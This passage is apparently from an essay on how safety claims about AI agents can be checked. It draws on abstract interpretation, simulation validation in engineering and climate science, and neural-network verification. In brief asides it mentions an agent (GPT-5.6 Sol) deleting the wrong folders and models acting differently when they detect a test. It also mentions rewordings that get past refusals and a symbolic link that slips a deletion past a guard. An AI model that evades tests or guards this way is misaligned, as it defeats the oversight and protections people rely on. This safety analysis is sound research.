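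In the example, a session that is always in A reaches one limit and a session that is always in B reaches the other. In general, the interval can be wider than the real system's range. One reason, described in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026), is that the imaginary adversary may pick values that the real system draws at random. The interval from 0 to 1 is always correct, but it is difficult to find groups whose members behave similarly enough to give a narrow one.

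### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general method for building sound abstractions of computer programs. The analyst runs the program on descriptions of sets of values rather than on particular values.

Suppose a script moves between folders and deletes temporary files. Let d be the number of levels the current folder is below the working folder, so d = 0 is the working folder and d = −1 is the folder that contains it. The script is safe if it never deletes anything while d is negative. An analyst tracks only an interval that is certain to contain d, starting with [0, 0].

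Each command then needs a counterpart that works on intervals. Entering a subfolder adds 1 to both ends, and going up a level subtracts 1 from both. Where two paths through the script meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers the intervals from both paths. For the analysis to be sound, each counterpart must cover everything the real command could do to any value in the interval.

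Loops need an extra step called widening. If the script enters subfolders an unknown number of times, the interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and would never stop growing. When the upper end keeps rising, the analyser replaces it with infinity. Another pass through the loop leaves [0, ∞) unchanged, so the analysis ends. It has proved that d is never negative in an unlimited number of possible runs, without running the script. Cousot (2000) contrasts this with testing in *Abstract Interpretation*, writing that the analysis "covers all possible cases".

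The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the script enters a subfolder only if a certain setting is on, and later goes back up only if the same setting is on. After the first choice, the interval is [0, 1]. At the second, going up from anywhere in that interval gives [−1, 0], and staying put gives [0, 1]. The analyser combines these into [−1, 1] and warns that the script may leave the working folder. No real run does so, because only runs that went down come back up, but the interval does not record which runs went down.

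*A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes the method as "sound (and sometimes complete) approximation". An analysis is complete if it loses nothing relevant to the question. Rice's theorem makes some loss unavoidable for an analyser that must handle every program, and abstract interpretation, like Rust's compiler, accepts false alarms rather than missed errors.

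### Refining an abstraction after a false alarm

Recording the setting as well as the depth would remove the false alarm, but recording everything would recreate the original system. The analyst therefore needs a way to choose which details to add. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a three-step procedure that automates this choice.

1. Group the detailed states, and let group G lead to group H whenever at least one state in G leads to at least one in H.
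2. Check the property on the groups. If it holds, it holds for the original too, and the work is finished. If it fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of groups that breaks the property. Replay the sequence on the original. If the original can follow it, the error is real.
3. If the original can't follow it, find the group where the replay gets stuck and split that group so that the false path disappears. Then return to step 2.

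Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always turns red again. If a simplified model groups green and yellow together as "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The model can then stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes this false path. Here the split restores the original light, but in a large system most groups may never need splitting.

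The procedure found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that two existing checkers could not handle. The design has about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit, so it can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The new program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and refined the abstraction three times to find the error. For the class of properties that Clarke and colleagues consider, the procedure always ends with a proof or a real counterexample, because a finite system allows only finitely many splits. In the worst case, though, it reconstructs the whole system. Finding the smallest refinement that removes a false path is NP-hard, so the program uses a reasonably small one.

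The chip was tractable despite its 10¹⁵⁰ states because of how it was described. Clarke and colleagues form their first groups of states from conditions written in the design, such as "x < y", which determine what happens next for all the states that satisfy them. A language model has no written condition that separates prompts that lead to a deletion from prompts that don't. A tester can easily replay a suspected counterexample by running the model, but it is hard to know what every prompt in a group can lead to. Any abstraction built for networks has to solve that problem without such conditions.

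### Why coarse descriptions work in physics

Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas well from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking individual molecules. Several features of the physical world make this possible.

One condition that lets a simpler model stand in for a complex system is separation of scales. Molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, so the details of their motion even out long before the temperature of a room changes noticeably. Separation of scales would also make the merged model of the file assistant usable. If the assistant drew its hidden state afresh before every command, with a 99% chance of A, forcing it into B would raise the risk for one command only. The rate of 0.00199 would be right from the next command on.

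Conservation laws show which quantities a simpler model should keep. Energy, momentum and mass can move but cannot vanish, so over large distances they change slowly, while most other details of the molecular motion disappear at once. The equations for fluid flow describe these conserved quantities and little else.

Symmetry can make merging exact. Atay and colleagues prove that if swapping the states within groups leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, the chain is lumpable. Rain and snow in Oz can be swapped in this way. In a larger example, a model of opinion, 100 people each hold one of two views. At each step, one person meets another and either copies that person's view or, with a fixed probability, adopts the opposite one. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the people are interchangeable, and the model only needs to track how many hold the first view. This reduces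 about 10³⁰ states to 101.

When the symmetry breaks, the current total is no longer enough to predict the next one. Atay and colleagues divide the 100 people into two communities of 50, where people meet members of the other community less often than members of their own. A total of 50 may now mean that one community is unanimously for and the other unanimously against, or that both are evenly split, and these situations develop differently. Past totals then help to predict the next one, so the coarse model has memory although the detailed one does not. Counting each community separately makes the coarse model exact again, with 51 × 51 = 2,601 states.

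Large-scale behaviour often depends little on small-scale detail. Water and air consist of very different molecules, yet the same flow equations describe both, with different values for a few constants such as viscosity. Near certain phase transitions, even fluids and magnets follow the same mathematical laws. Physicists explain this by renormalisation, a procedure that repeatedly averages over small distances until most microscopic differences vanish.

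Coarse descriptions fail when a system lacks these features. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so states that a coarse model treats as identical soon have different futures. Averages may still be predictable, which is why a climate model can be useful decades ahead when a weather forecast is not. In a strongly history-dependent system, the present coarse state is not enough to predict what happens next. For example, the magnetisation of a piece of steel depends on past magnetic fields as well as the present one.

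Averaging can also go wrong when the parts respond nonlinearly, as Atay and colleagues show for models of the brain. Suppose neurons fire when their voltage exceeds 1.5, and half are at 0 and half at 2. The average voltage is 1, which suggests none will fire, but half do. Coveney and Highfield (2021), in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, find computational methods powerful in relatively simple fields with a firm theory, but are much more cautious about systems with many dimensions, nonlinearity, chaos and long-range correlations. A large language model clearly has at least the first two of these properties.

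### Whether trained networks have similar regularities

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, and compares its findings to ones in physics. It likens scaling laws, which predict how a network's average error falls as its size and training data grow, to simple empirical laws such as Boyle's law for gases. It also likens the behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite width to the limit in which a gas has infinitely many molecules. The paper notes that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, which is an advantage over most natural sciences.

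This is good evidence that something about networks is simple. But the theory mostly describes training and coarse statistics, and Simon and colleagues say it favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Knowing whether the file assistant can ever delete the home folder requires regularities in what a trained model does, and the evidence for those varies by property.

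Networks have symmetries, such as the interchangeable hidden units in Agarwal's argument, but these make different settings of the weights equivalent and don't reduce the number of prompts to test. A symmetry between prompts would be more useful, because a test on one wording would then cover all its paraphrases. Paraphrases are approximately interchangeable in this sense. Moshood and colleagues' automatic rewordings only rarely got a model to comply with a harmful request it had refused. Treating paraphrases as interchangeable may therefore be reasonable for estimating a failure rate, but it is unsafe for a claim about attackers, who can keep rewording a request until they find a wording that works.

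Separation of scales is more doubtful. The initial details of a gas stop mattering almost at once, whereas developers build language models to use anything in the context window, and an instruction at the top of a long document can matter thousands of tokens later. Zekri and colleagues prove that the influence of the chain's starting text eventually fades. In their 14-state example, this took about 300 steps at the ordinary level of randomness, about 30 when they doubled it, and more than a million when they cut it to a fifth. The theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful for a large model, because the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window of text to another, which cannot exceed one divided by the number of such texts. For GPT-3, the guarantee applies only after more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The influence may fade much sooner in real models, but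 the theorem does not show that it does. Developers can prevent earlier tasks from affecting later ones by starting each task with an empty context and a restored disk, provided that nothing else carries over.

Nobody has found a conservation law in a trained network that bears on a safety property. In idealised models of training, certain combinations of weights stay constant, but a deployed model's weights are all constant anyway. The closest counterpart for the file assistant is a sandbox that engineers put around it to keep files outside the working folder unchanged.

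The evidence is most divided on insensitivity to detail. Simon and colleagues support it by citing common tendencies and similar internal representations across different networks, along with scaling laws that hold in many settings. But Rabanser and colleagues attribute some of their agents' inconsistency to causes as small as rounding, and the CoinRun agents' good training scores did not reveal that they would miss the coin once it moved. These findings are compatible because a quantity averaged over millions of texts can be very stable while individual outcomes are not. A scaling law that predicts average error to within 1% would hold equally well whether the assistant deleted the home folder in one session in a million or one in ten thousand.

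## How simulation-based sciences test their models

Few physical simulations are exact or sound abstractions of what they simulate. A simulation of a spacecraft returning to Earth leaves out some processes and simplifies others, and no theorem bounds the resulting error. Engineers still rely on such simulations after testing them in a sequence of steps that a 2012 National Research Council report describes. They check that the code solves its equations correctly, estimate the remaining numerical error, compare the results with experiments, and work out how uncertain the final prediction is.

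A centre at the University of Texas at Austin applied this sequence to a space capsule that enters the atmosphere at at least 20 times the speed of sound. A heat shield protects the capsule by gradually burning away, and if none of the shield is left, the capsule burns up. The researchers wanted to predict how fast the shield wears away at peak heating. They couldn't measure this directly because no laboratory can reproduce the conditions and flight tests cost too much to cover every trajectory.

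### Checking the computation

The best way to check code is to run it on a problem with a known answer. Realistic equations rarely have known solutions, so programmers often choose the answer first and build a problem to fit it. Suppose a program solves the equation u′ = −u. The programmer picks any convenient function, such as sin t, and works out what extra term would make it the correct solution. The derivative of sin t is cos t, so sin t solves

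u′ = −u + (cos t + sin t), starting from u = 0.

The programmer adds the term in brackets, runs the program and compares its output with sin t. This is the method of manufactured solutions.

The test also covers how quickly the error shrinks. A simulation divides space and time into small steps, and for many methods theory predicts that halving the step size will cut the error to a quarter. When the Texas researchers tried this on their turbulence code, the error didn't approach zero however fine they made the grid, and they found a bug in how they had programmed the equations. After they fixed it, the error shrank, but more slowly than theory predicted, because of a second, long-standing bug in a software library the code used.

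Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, report that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the rate at which the error shrinks. Their blind tests also include kinds of mistake that the method can't detect. Comparing two programs provides weaker evidence. The National Research Council does not count it as verification, partly because the programs often include different effects and so solve slightly different problems.

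Correct code still gives approximate answers. Engineers can estimate the error on a real problem by running the simulation on two grids with different spacing. Suppose a coarse grid gives 10.4 and one with half the spacing gives 10.1. If halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, the difference of 0.3 is three quarters of the coarse grid's error. That error is therefore about 0.4, the finer grid's error is about 0.1, and the exact answer is about 10.0. The calculation fails if the grids are too coarse for the error to shrink at the theoretical rate. Mathematicians can guarantee tight bounds on the error for some simple linear equations, but the National Research Council found no comparably tight bounds for problems with nonlinearity, randomness or several interacting physical processes.

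### Testing the parts before the whole

The Texas researchers divided re-entry into processes, including turbulence, thermal radiation, the chemistry of the hot air and the response of the shield material. Experiments on a single process are fairly cheap, so plenty of data exist for testing each part of the model. Experiments that combine processes cost more and are rarer, and data on the complete system are the scarcest.

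An experiment on turbulence alone can't measure how fast a heat shield wears away, so the researchers chose a quantity it could measure, the heat flowing into the wall, which drives the wear. The National Research Council warns that in this approach, the parts of the model that connect one process to another are tested less rigorously than the processes themselves, because data become scarce at the higher levels. Ferguson, Rider and Kupresanin, three scientists from the US nuclear weapons laboratories, similarly warn in *Holistic, Hierarchical VVUQ as the Scientific Method for PSAAP* that large-scale experiments may contradict conclusions drawn from small-scale ones.

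The deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol show why the connections between actions matter for an agent too. Redefining HOME and deleting a temporary folder are each harmless alone. The agent could have passed a separate test of each action and still confused the folders when it did one after the other.

Most models contain constants that researchers adjust until the output fits the measurements, a step called calibration. A good fit to the measurements used for calibration is weak evidence that the model is right. The National Research Council recommends holdout tests, in which researchers set aside some data during calibration and then compare the model's predictions with them. It also recommends repeating measurements under the same conditions, because researchers can't distinguish a model error from a measurement error with a single reading.

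### Model discrepancy

Even a well-calibrated model differs from reality. Statisticians commonly describe the difference in a form that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y(x) is the observation under conditions x, and η(x, θ) is the simulator's output when its adjustable constants have the values θ. The model discrepancy, δ(x), is the gap between simulator and reality that remains even with the best values of θ. The last term, ε, is measurement error.

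The National Research Council illustrates discrepancy with balls dropped from a 60-metre tower. A simulator that includes gravity but ignores air resistance predicts a bowling ball's fall time well, but its times for a basketball or a baseball are too short. An analyst can correct the predictions by adding a fixed amount of time per metre of the drop, with a larger amount for less dense balls.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a correction can fail beyond the range of the data. Suppose a ball can't fall faster than 20 metres a second, which is roughly right for a basketball. Fitting the correction to drops from 20, 40 and 60 metres gives about 0.0136 seconds per metre, and the corrected simulator matches all three times to within about 0.1 seconds. If the measurement error were that large, the simulator would appear to have no discrepancy left. But it predicts 5.9 seconds for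 a 100-metre drop that really takes 6.4, and 27.8 seconds for a 1,000-metre drop that really takes 51.4.

Analysts can't detect this problem from the data up to 60 metres, because many formulas for δ fit those data about equally well but disagree beyond 60 metres. A formula for air resistance would do much better than the fixed correction, because it accounts for why the ball stops accelerating. The National Research Council says more generally that a correction with a physical basis usually works over a wider range. When the correction is only a curve fitted to the data, analysts can trust it only near those data.

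A second difficulty is that a change in δ can offset an error in θ. The analyst could set gravity too low in the simulator and compensate with a smaller correction, and the total would fit nearly as well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the constants are right, which matters when someone uses them in another setting.

Deciding which cases count as near the data is also hard. An analyst might describe each drop by its height and the ball's radius and density, and trust predictions for a softball because its radius and density lie between those of balls already tested. But a softball also has a different surface, which may affect how it falls. The National Research Council points out that if analysts record only a few features, two cases may look alike but differ in a way that matters, while if they record every feature that might matter, almost every new case falls outside the range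 of the old ones. Analysts need knowledge of the subject to choose the features, because mathematics alone can't determine which are relevant. A language model's input may contain thousands of tokens, so there are far more candidate features, and much less is known about which ones matter.

### Carrying uncertainty into the prediction

Researchers usually use simulation to estimate how uncertainty affects a model's prediction. They give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, draw a value from each, run the model, and repeat this many times. The outputs give a prediction such as "between 3 and 7, with probability 0.9". If a run takes hours, they replace the model with an emulator, a faster approximation that adds its own error.

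The result depends heavily on how researchers assume the uncertainties are related. For example, a system might have 15 components that fail independently, each with a probability between 0.002 and 0.007, and the system fails if any one of them does. Its failure probability is 0.03 if all the components are at the bottom of the range and 0.10 if all are at the top. The interval is narrower if an analyst also assumes that each component's probability is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, regardless of the others. The National Research Council gives this narrower interval as 0.060 to 0.070, although a direct calculation from the same assumptions gives roughly 0.055 to 0.076 at 95% confidence.

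The narrower interval is more useful for planning, but it can be wrong if something such as a bad batch of solder has raised all 15 probabilities together. Like the intervals of a sound abstraction, the wider one allows for every combination of probabilities in the range, but it may be too wide to guide a decision. Both intervals depend on the components failing independently. Without that assumption, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from 0.002, if all the components always fail together, to 0.105, if no two ever fail at once.

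When a prediction is made repeatedly, people can measure its error directly. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts of the high temperature fell within 6°F of the true value. Predicting that tomorrow will be as warm as today needed a margin of 14°F to reach 90%. This comparison doesn't require understanding how either method works. People can measure a language model's failure rate in everyday use the same way, provided that someone detects the failures and everyday use doesn't change much.

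### Predicting the load on a car's suspension

A prototype car can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so carmakers would like simulations to replace some of their road tests. The National Research Council describes a 2007 study by Bayarri and colleagues of a program that predicts the forces on a suspension when a car hits a pothole. The aim was to replace most of the maker's own track tests, which are separate from the tests regulators require before a car goes on sale.

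The program had nine uncertain inputs. Two were constants that describe damping, and the other seven, such as the car's mass and the properties of its tyres, vary slightly from one car to the next. The researchers ran the program with 65 combinations of these inputs. They then fitted a car with sensors and drove it over the track seven times. Over the three metres of track that the researchers analysed, the engineers found the discrepancy acceptable except for a spike when the car hit the pothole, which was the event the program had to predict.

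The researchers then predicted the forces on a different type of car before anyone had driven it over the track. They assumed that the program would be wrong by the same proportion as before and corrected its output to match. When they later drove the car over the track, the corrected predictions were imperfect but considerably more accurate than the uncorrected ones. This is good evidence because the researchers committed to a prediction that could have failed. However, the test covered only one new car, which was similar enough in design for them to reuse the same computer representation.

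OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on the same kind of assumption, though the car engineers could defend theirs with the physics of suspensions. OpenAI measured the discrepancy between simulated and real violation rates for GPT-5.5. Anyone who expects a similar error in the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that the discrepancy carries over from one model to the next.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

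The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. Every year since the mid-1990s, its weapons laboratories have had to judge whether the stockpile would still work. They use computer models, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records of past explosions and the opinions of weapon designers. Eardley (2005), reviewing the method for the US government, noted that the moratorium on tests "precludes direct experimental verification".

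Since 2001 the laboratories have organised this evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties. They divide a weapon's operation into stages, called performance gates, each of which must succeed. For each gate they calculate the margin M, which is the distance between expected performance and the point of failure, and the total uncertainty U.

The National Academies gave an unclassified example in a 2009 evaluation. A detonator needs 100 volts, and tests on many detonators show that this varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts and varies by at most 10. The margin (M) is 150 − 100 = 50 volts and the uncertainty (U) is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, so M/U is about 3.3.

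The meaning of the ratio depends on whether the uncertainties are strict limits or standard deviations. If 5 and 10 volts are strict limits, the system always supplies at least 140 volts and the detonator never needs more than 105. This supports a universal claim about one gate, that the detonator cannot fail for lack of voltage. If they are standard deviations of independent, normally distributed quantities, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 volts. A failure then requires a deviation of about 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. This is a rate claim, and it depends on the normal distribution being accurate far from the average, where there are hardly any data.

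If M/U falls towards 1, the laboratories can increase the margin or reduce the uncertainty. The National Research Council notes that these goals can conflict. Altering a weapon to increase its margin may take it further from the designs tested in past explosions, which adds uncertainty. According to the National Academies, the ratio is most useful for following one weapon over time, for example as the gas inside it ages.

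The National Research Council committee that carried out the 2009 evaluation called the framework sound and valuable but found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the gates and their margins. This is a serious limitation, because a warhead with a large M/U at every known gate could still fail in a way nobody has listed. The committee also concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without exploding one, if the design were close enough to designs already tested, and asked them to find ways to measure that closeness. Congress had by then refused to fund the proposed new warhead for 2008.

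In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Senate that the laboratories' leaders had again certified the stockpile and that there was no technical need for explosive tests, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. The US has carried out 1,030 tests, according to the same article, so the models are backed by an unusually large amount of full-scale data. But some experts want explosive tests to resume because the weapons are ageing, as The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reported in March 2026. More than thirty years of annual certificates can't settle that dispute, because they record expert judgements that the US has not checked by exploding a weapon since 1992.

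### Climate models

Climate scientists have only one Earth and can't wait until 2100 to check a forecast. One test they can run now is a hindcast, in which they start a model from past conditions and compare its output with what happened next. A hindcast is a fair test only of features they did not use to calibrate the model, and it tests the model only under past conditions.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in testing a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland and using it to make predictions. Each step involves more complicated processes than the one before and has less data to support it. Researchers first check the code on simple artificial problems. They then calibrate the model with measurements of how fast the glacier's surface moves, and test it on the past decade's changes in the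 grounding line, where the ice leaves the rock and begins to float. Finally, they predict how much ice the glacier will have gained or lost by 2100.

Another substitute is an ensemble, a collection of models from different research groups. Suppose each model's prediction has an error with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 models has a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2°C. But research groups share theories, data and sometimes code, so their models tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is

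√(0.5 + 0.5/25) = 0.72°C,

and however many models join the ensemble, it can't fall below 0.71°C. The National Research Council observes that the usual statistical methods don't account for such dependence, so the uncertainty they report shrinks as the ensemble grows. It doubts that this is justified, since even infinitely many models would share the gaps in present knowledge of the climate.

Ensembles work much better for weather than for long-term climate, because forecasters can compare them with new observations every day and learn how much weight to give each model. Agreement among models is useful when people have checked how it relates to accuracy, which nobody can do for the climate of 2100. The same reasoning applies when a team asks several language models to judge whether an assistant behaved safely, because models with similar training data may miss the same problems.

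None of this is a reason to ignore climate models. The National Research Council rejects the extremes of treating the best available model as reality and never using a model until it is proved accurate. Waiting for proof is also a decision, and it could cause harm.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean showing that a model is true. Natural systems are open, so researchers never know all the inputs and processes that matter. A match between predictions and observations doesn't prove the model true either, because a different model might match equally well, or two errors in the same model might cancel out. They thought observations could confirm a model to some degree,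 but that models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

Researchers are building models of how radioactive material from 659 underground nuclear tests at Yucca Flat in Nevada will spread through groundwater over the next 1,000 years. They can measure the rock and water only at scattered wells, and they will not live to check the final prediction. A model can also fit the available data while leaving out an important process. In 1999, Annie Kersting and colleagues reported that plutonium from a Nevada test had travelled 1.3 kilometres through groundwater attached to tiny particles, a finding cited by the National Research Council. A model without those particles would have underestimated how far the plutonium could travel.

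The philosopher Wendy Parker argues instead that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Even a false model can meet that standard. The simulator that ignores air is false for every ball, but it is adequate for predicting, to within a fraction of a second, how long a bowling ball takes to fall from a 60-metre tower. It is inadequate for a basketball. The National Research Council similarly says that simply calling a model "validated" is unjustified. A proper statement specifies the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

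Parker's standard overcomes the objection that validation is impossible, since researchers don't need the whole truth about a system to predict one quantity well enough. But the concern about missing processes remains. To show that a groundwater model is adequate for a prediction 1,000 years ahead, researchers still need a reason to think that nothing they left out will matter by then, and a good fit to recent data doesn't provide one.

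A language model is less open than an aquifer in one respect, because engineers have its complete weights and can run it on any input they choose. But the users, files and web pages that supply its inputs are as open as any natural system. The objection by Oreskes and her colleagues is therefore weaker against claims about what a model does with a given input than against claims about which inputs it will receive.

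Coveney and Highfield look for a firm theory before they trust a simulation. In physics and chemistry, such theory helps researchers design experiments and spot implausible results. Engineers add careful testing because lives depend on their calculations. Biology has few theories as powerful, and its systems can be in so many states that detailed predictions often fail. Coveney and Highfield mention an analysis that found large uncertainty in the predictions of CovidSim, a program researchers used to forecast deaths from COVID-19. They are most critical of attempts to replace theory with patterns in large data sets, because false correlations multiply faster than true ones as the data grow. A surrogate fitted to records of a language model's behaviour is open to the same criticism.

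### The conditions behind the successes

The suspension study succeeded partly because the same theory of mechanics covered both cars, which gave the engineers a reason to apply the discrepancy found in one to the other. The formula for air resistance similarly justifies extending a prediction beyond 60 metres. Testers have no comparable theory of which features of a session affect whether the file assistant deletes the wrong folder, so they have to stay close to conditions that somebody has tried.

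Repeatable experiments are easier to arrange for language models than for almost any physical system. A tester can restore the disk to its original state and run the same session a thousand times, at far lower cost than a carmaker would face in repeating a physical test that often. Climate scientists can't rerun the twentieth century, and the US nuclear weapons laboratories have had to work without full-scale tests since 1992.

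Tests are informative about later use only if the system stays the same or changes in ways that people can track. The agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile has worried that repeated refurbishment will gradually move its warheads away from the designs that were test-detonated. A language model's weights don't age, but developers replace models every few months and may change the harness or standing instructions more often, so a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

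Finally, nearly everything physicists study behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, so they rarely need to state this as a condition. A softball, for example, takes the same time to fall whether or not anyone is timing it. A language model may behave differently during a test, because its input can contain signs that a test is under way and its behaviour can depend on anything in its input.

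## Simplified models of neural networks and AI agents

Anyone with a trained network's weights can calculate with them, even though the network has no written design to simplify. The most direct method uses abstract interpretation, replacing each number in the network's arithmetic with an interval.

### Bounds on a network's output

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. It has one hidden layer of two ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

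h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum of y is 2. It can't reach 4 because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The intervals omit this shared dependence on x₂.

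Straight lines give a tighter bound. When a unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, its output is never more than (z + 2)/2, the line that joins the outputs at the two ends. Adding the lines for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels out, but 3 is still more than 2.5. The last resort is to split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit's input is positive. If both are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. This network needed four cases, but one with n units of uncertain sign may need 2ⁿ cases.

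The bounds also loosen with depth. Suppose that each layer replaces two values, a and b, with ½(a + b) and ½(a − b), and adds a constant large enough to keep both positive, so that the ReLU units leave them unchanged. Every two layers then halve the range of the values. Interval arithmetic does not capture this because it treats a and b as unrelated, so its intervals keep their original width. After 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. Straight-line bounds would be exact here, because every unit's input is known to be positive. In a real network they loosen too, because each unit whose input could be positive or negative adds a gap between the line and the unit's true output.

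Researchers have compared their tools for verifying neural networks at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting the problem into cases, won every year from 2021 to 2025. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels change slightly. The image classifier VGG-16, one of the largest networks in the benchmarks, has about 138 million weights.

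Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers, which decide how much each token influences the others, multiply quantities that depend on the same input. Interval arithmetic ignores this shared dependence. For example, it puts x times x in [−1, 1] when x lies in [−1, 1], although a square can't be negative. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) developed tighter bounds for these products and proved, for small text classifiers, that replacing any of the words in a given sentence with synonyms would not change its label. Each proof covers only these variations of one sentence and a choice between a few labels.

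In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used library for testing software, argues that even a model with a few billion weights is much too large for current verification tools. He adds that a proof which treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers doesn't apply to the program that actually runs. A tool can allow for rounding, but this makes its bounds even looser.

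The size of the network is one obstacle to verifying the file assistant, and the range of possible prompts is another. The image proofs work because every input in a small region should get the same answer. In a region wide enough to contain every prompt, almost any command would be correct for some prompt, so the bounds would allow the assistant to write anything. Sound bounds on the network are therefore best suited to claims about every input in a small neighbourhood, but the rule against deleting files outside the folder applies to all prompts.

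### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Splitting a network into cases ignores how the network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and looked for a guaranteed lower limit on the share of inputs each network gets right. This limit is a claim about a rate, treating every possible input as equally likely, but it is supported by a proof rather than a sample.

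If K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The longest proof runs the network on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can rely on the mechanism that the researchers found, in which the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified version of this proof goes through the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, treating each pair as the largest and the runner-up, and checks whether the attention on the largest outweighs the worst effect the other numbers could have. This takes far less computation, but it counts some correct answers as possible errors, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

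Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the part of the network that no explanation covered. Suppose that 100 leftover terms each add between −0.01 and 0.01 to an output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and total about 0.1 or less, but a proof that uses no further information about them must allow for a total of 1. These allowances accumulate as the calculation continues.

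*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks trained on a different task, combining two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. The proof took a third of the time needed to check every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier interpretability research, which other researchers had found convincing, gave no useful bound on accuracy. The method is a valuable test of an explanation, but cutting the time by two-thirds would not make it feasible to check 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, and nobody has an explanation of a large language model precise enough to cut it much further.

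### Proofs about a model of the world

A bound on a network's output doesn't establish what the output will do to a disk, a factory or a patient. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs that cover these effects. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to represent both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and uncertainty that they can't.
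- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the file assistant, the world model might represent the disk as a tree of folders and treat everything below the working folder as inside it. A guard program blocks any deletion whose path leads outside the working folder, and the verifier proves that no file outside that folder can be deleted. The proof is correct, but real disks can also contain symbolic links, which look like folders but point to another location. If the working folder contains a link called "old" that points to the user's photographs, a command to delete everything in "old" passes the guard's check and deletes the photographs. The analyst can add links to the world model and repeat the proof, but the proof doesn't show what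 else the model leaves out.

Two critics of Guaranteed Safe AI, Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson, mainly object that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) singles out their critiques as the most substantive. Hatfield-Dodds says of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the effort on listing possible threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

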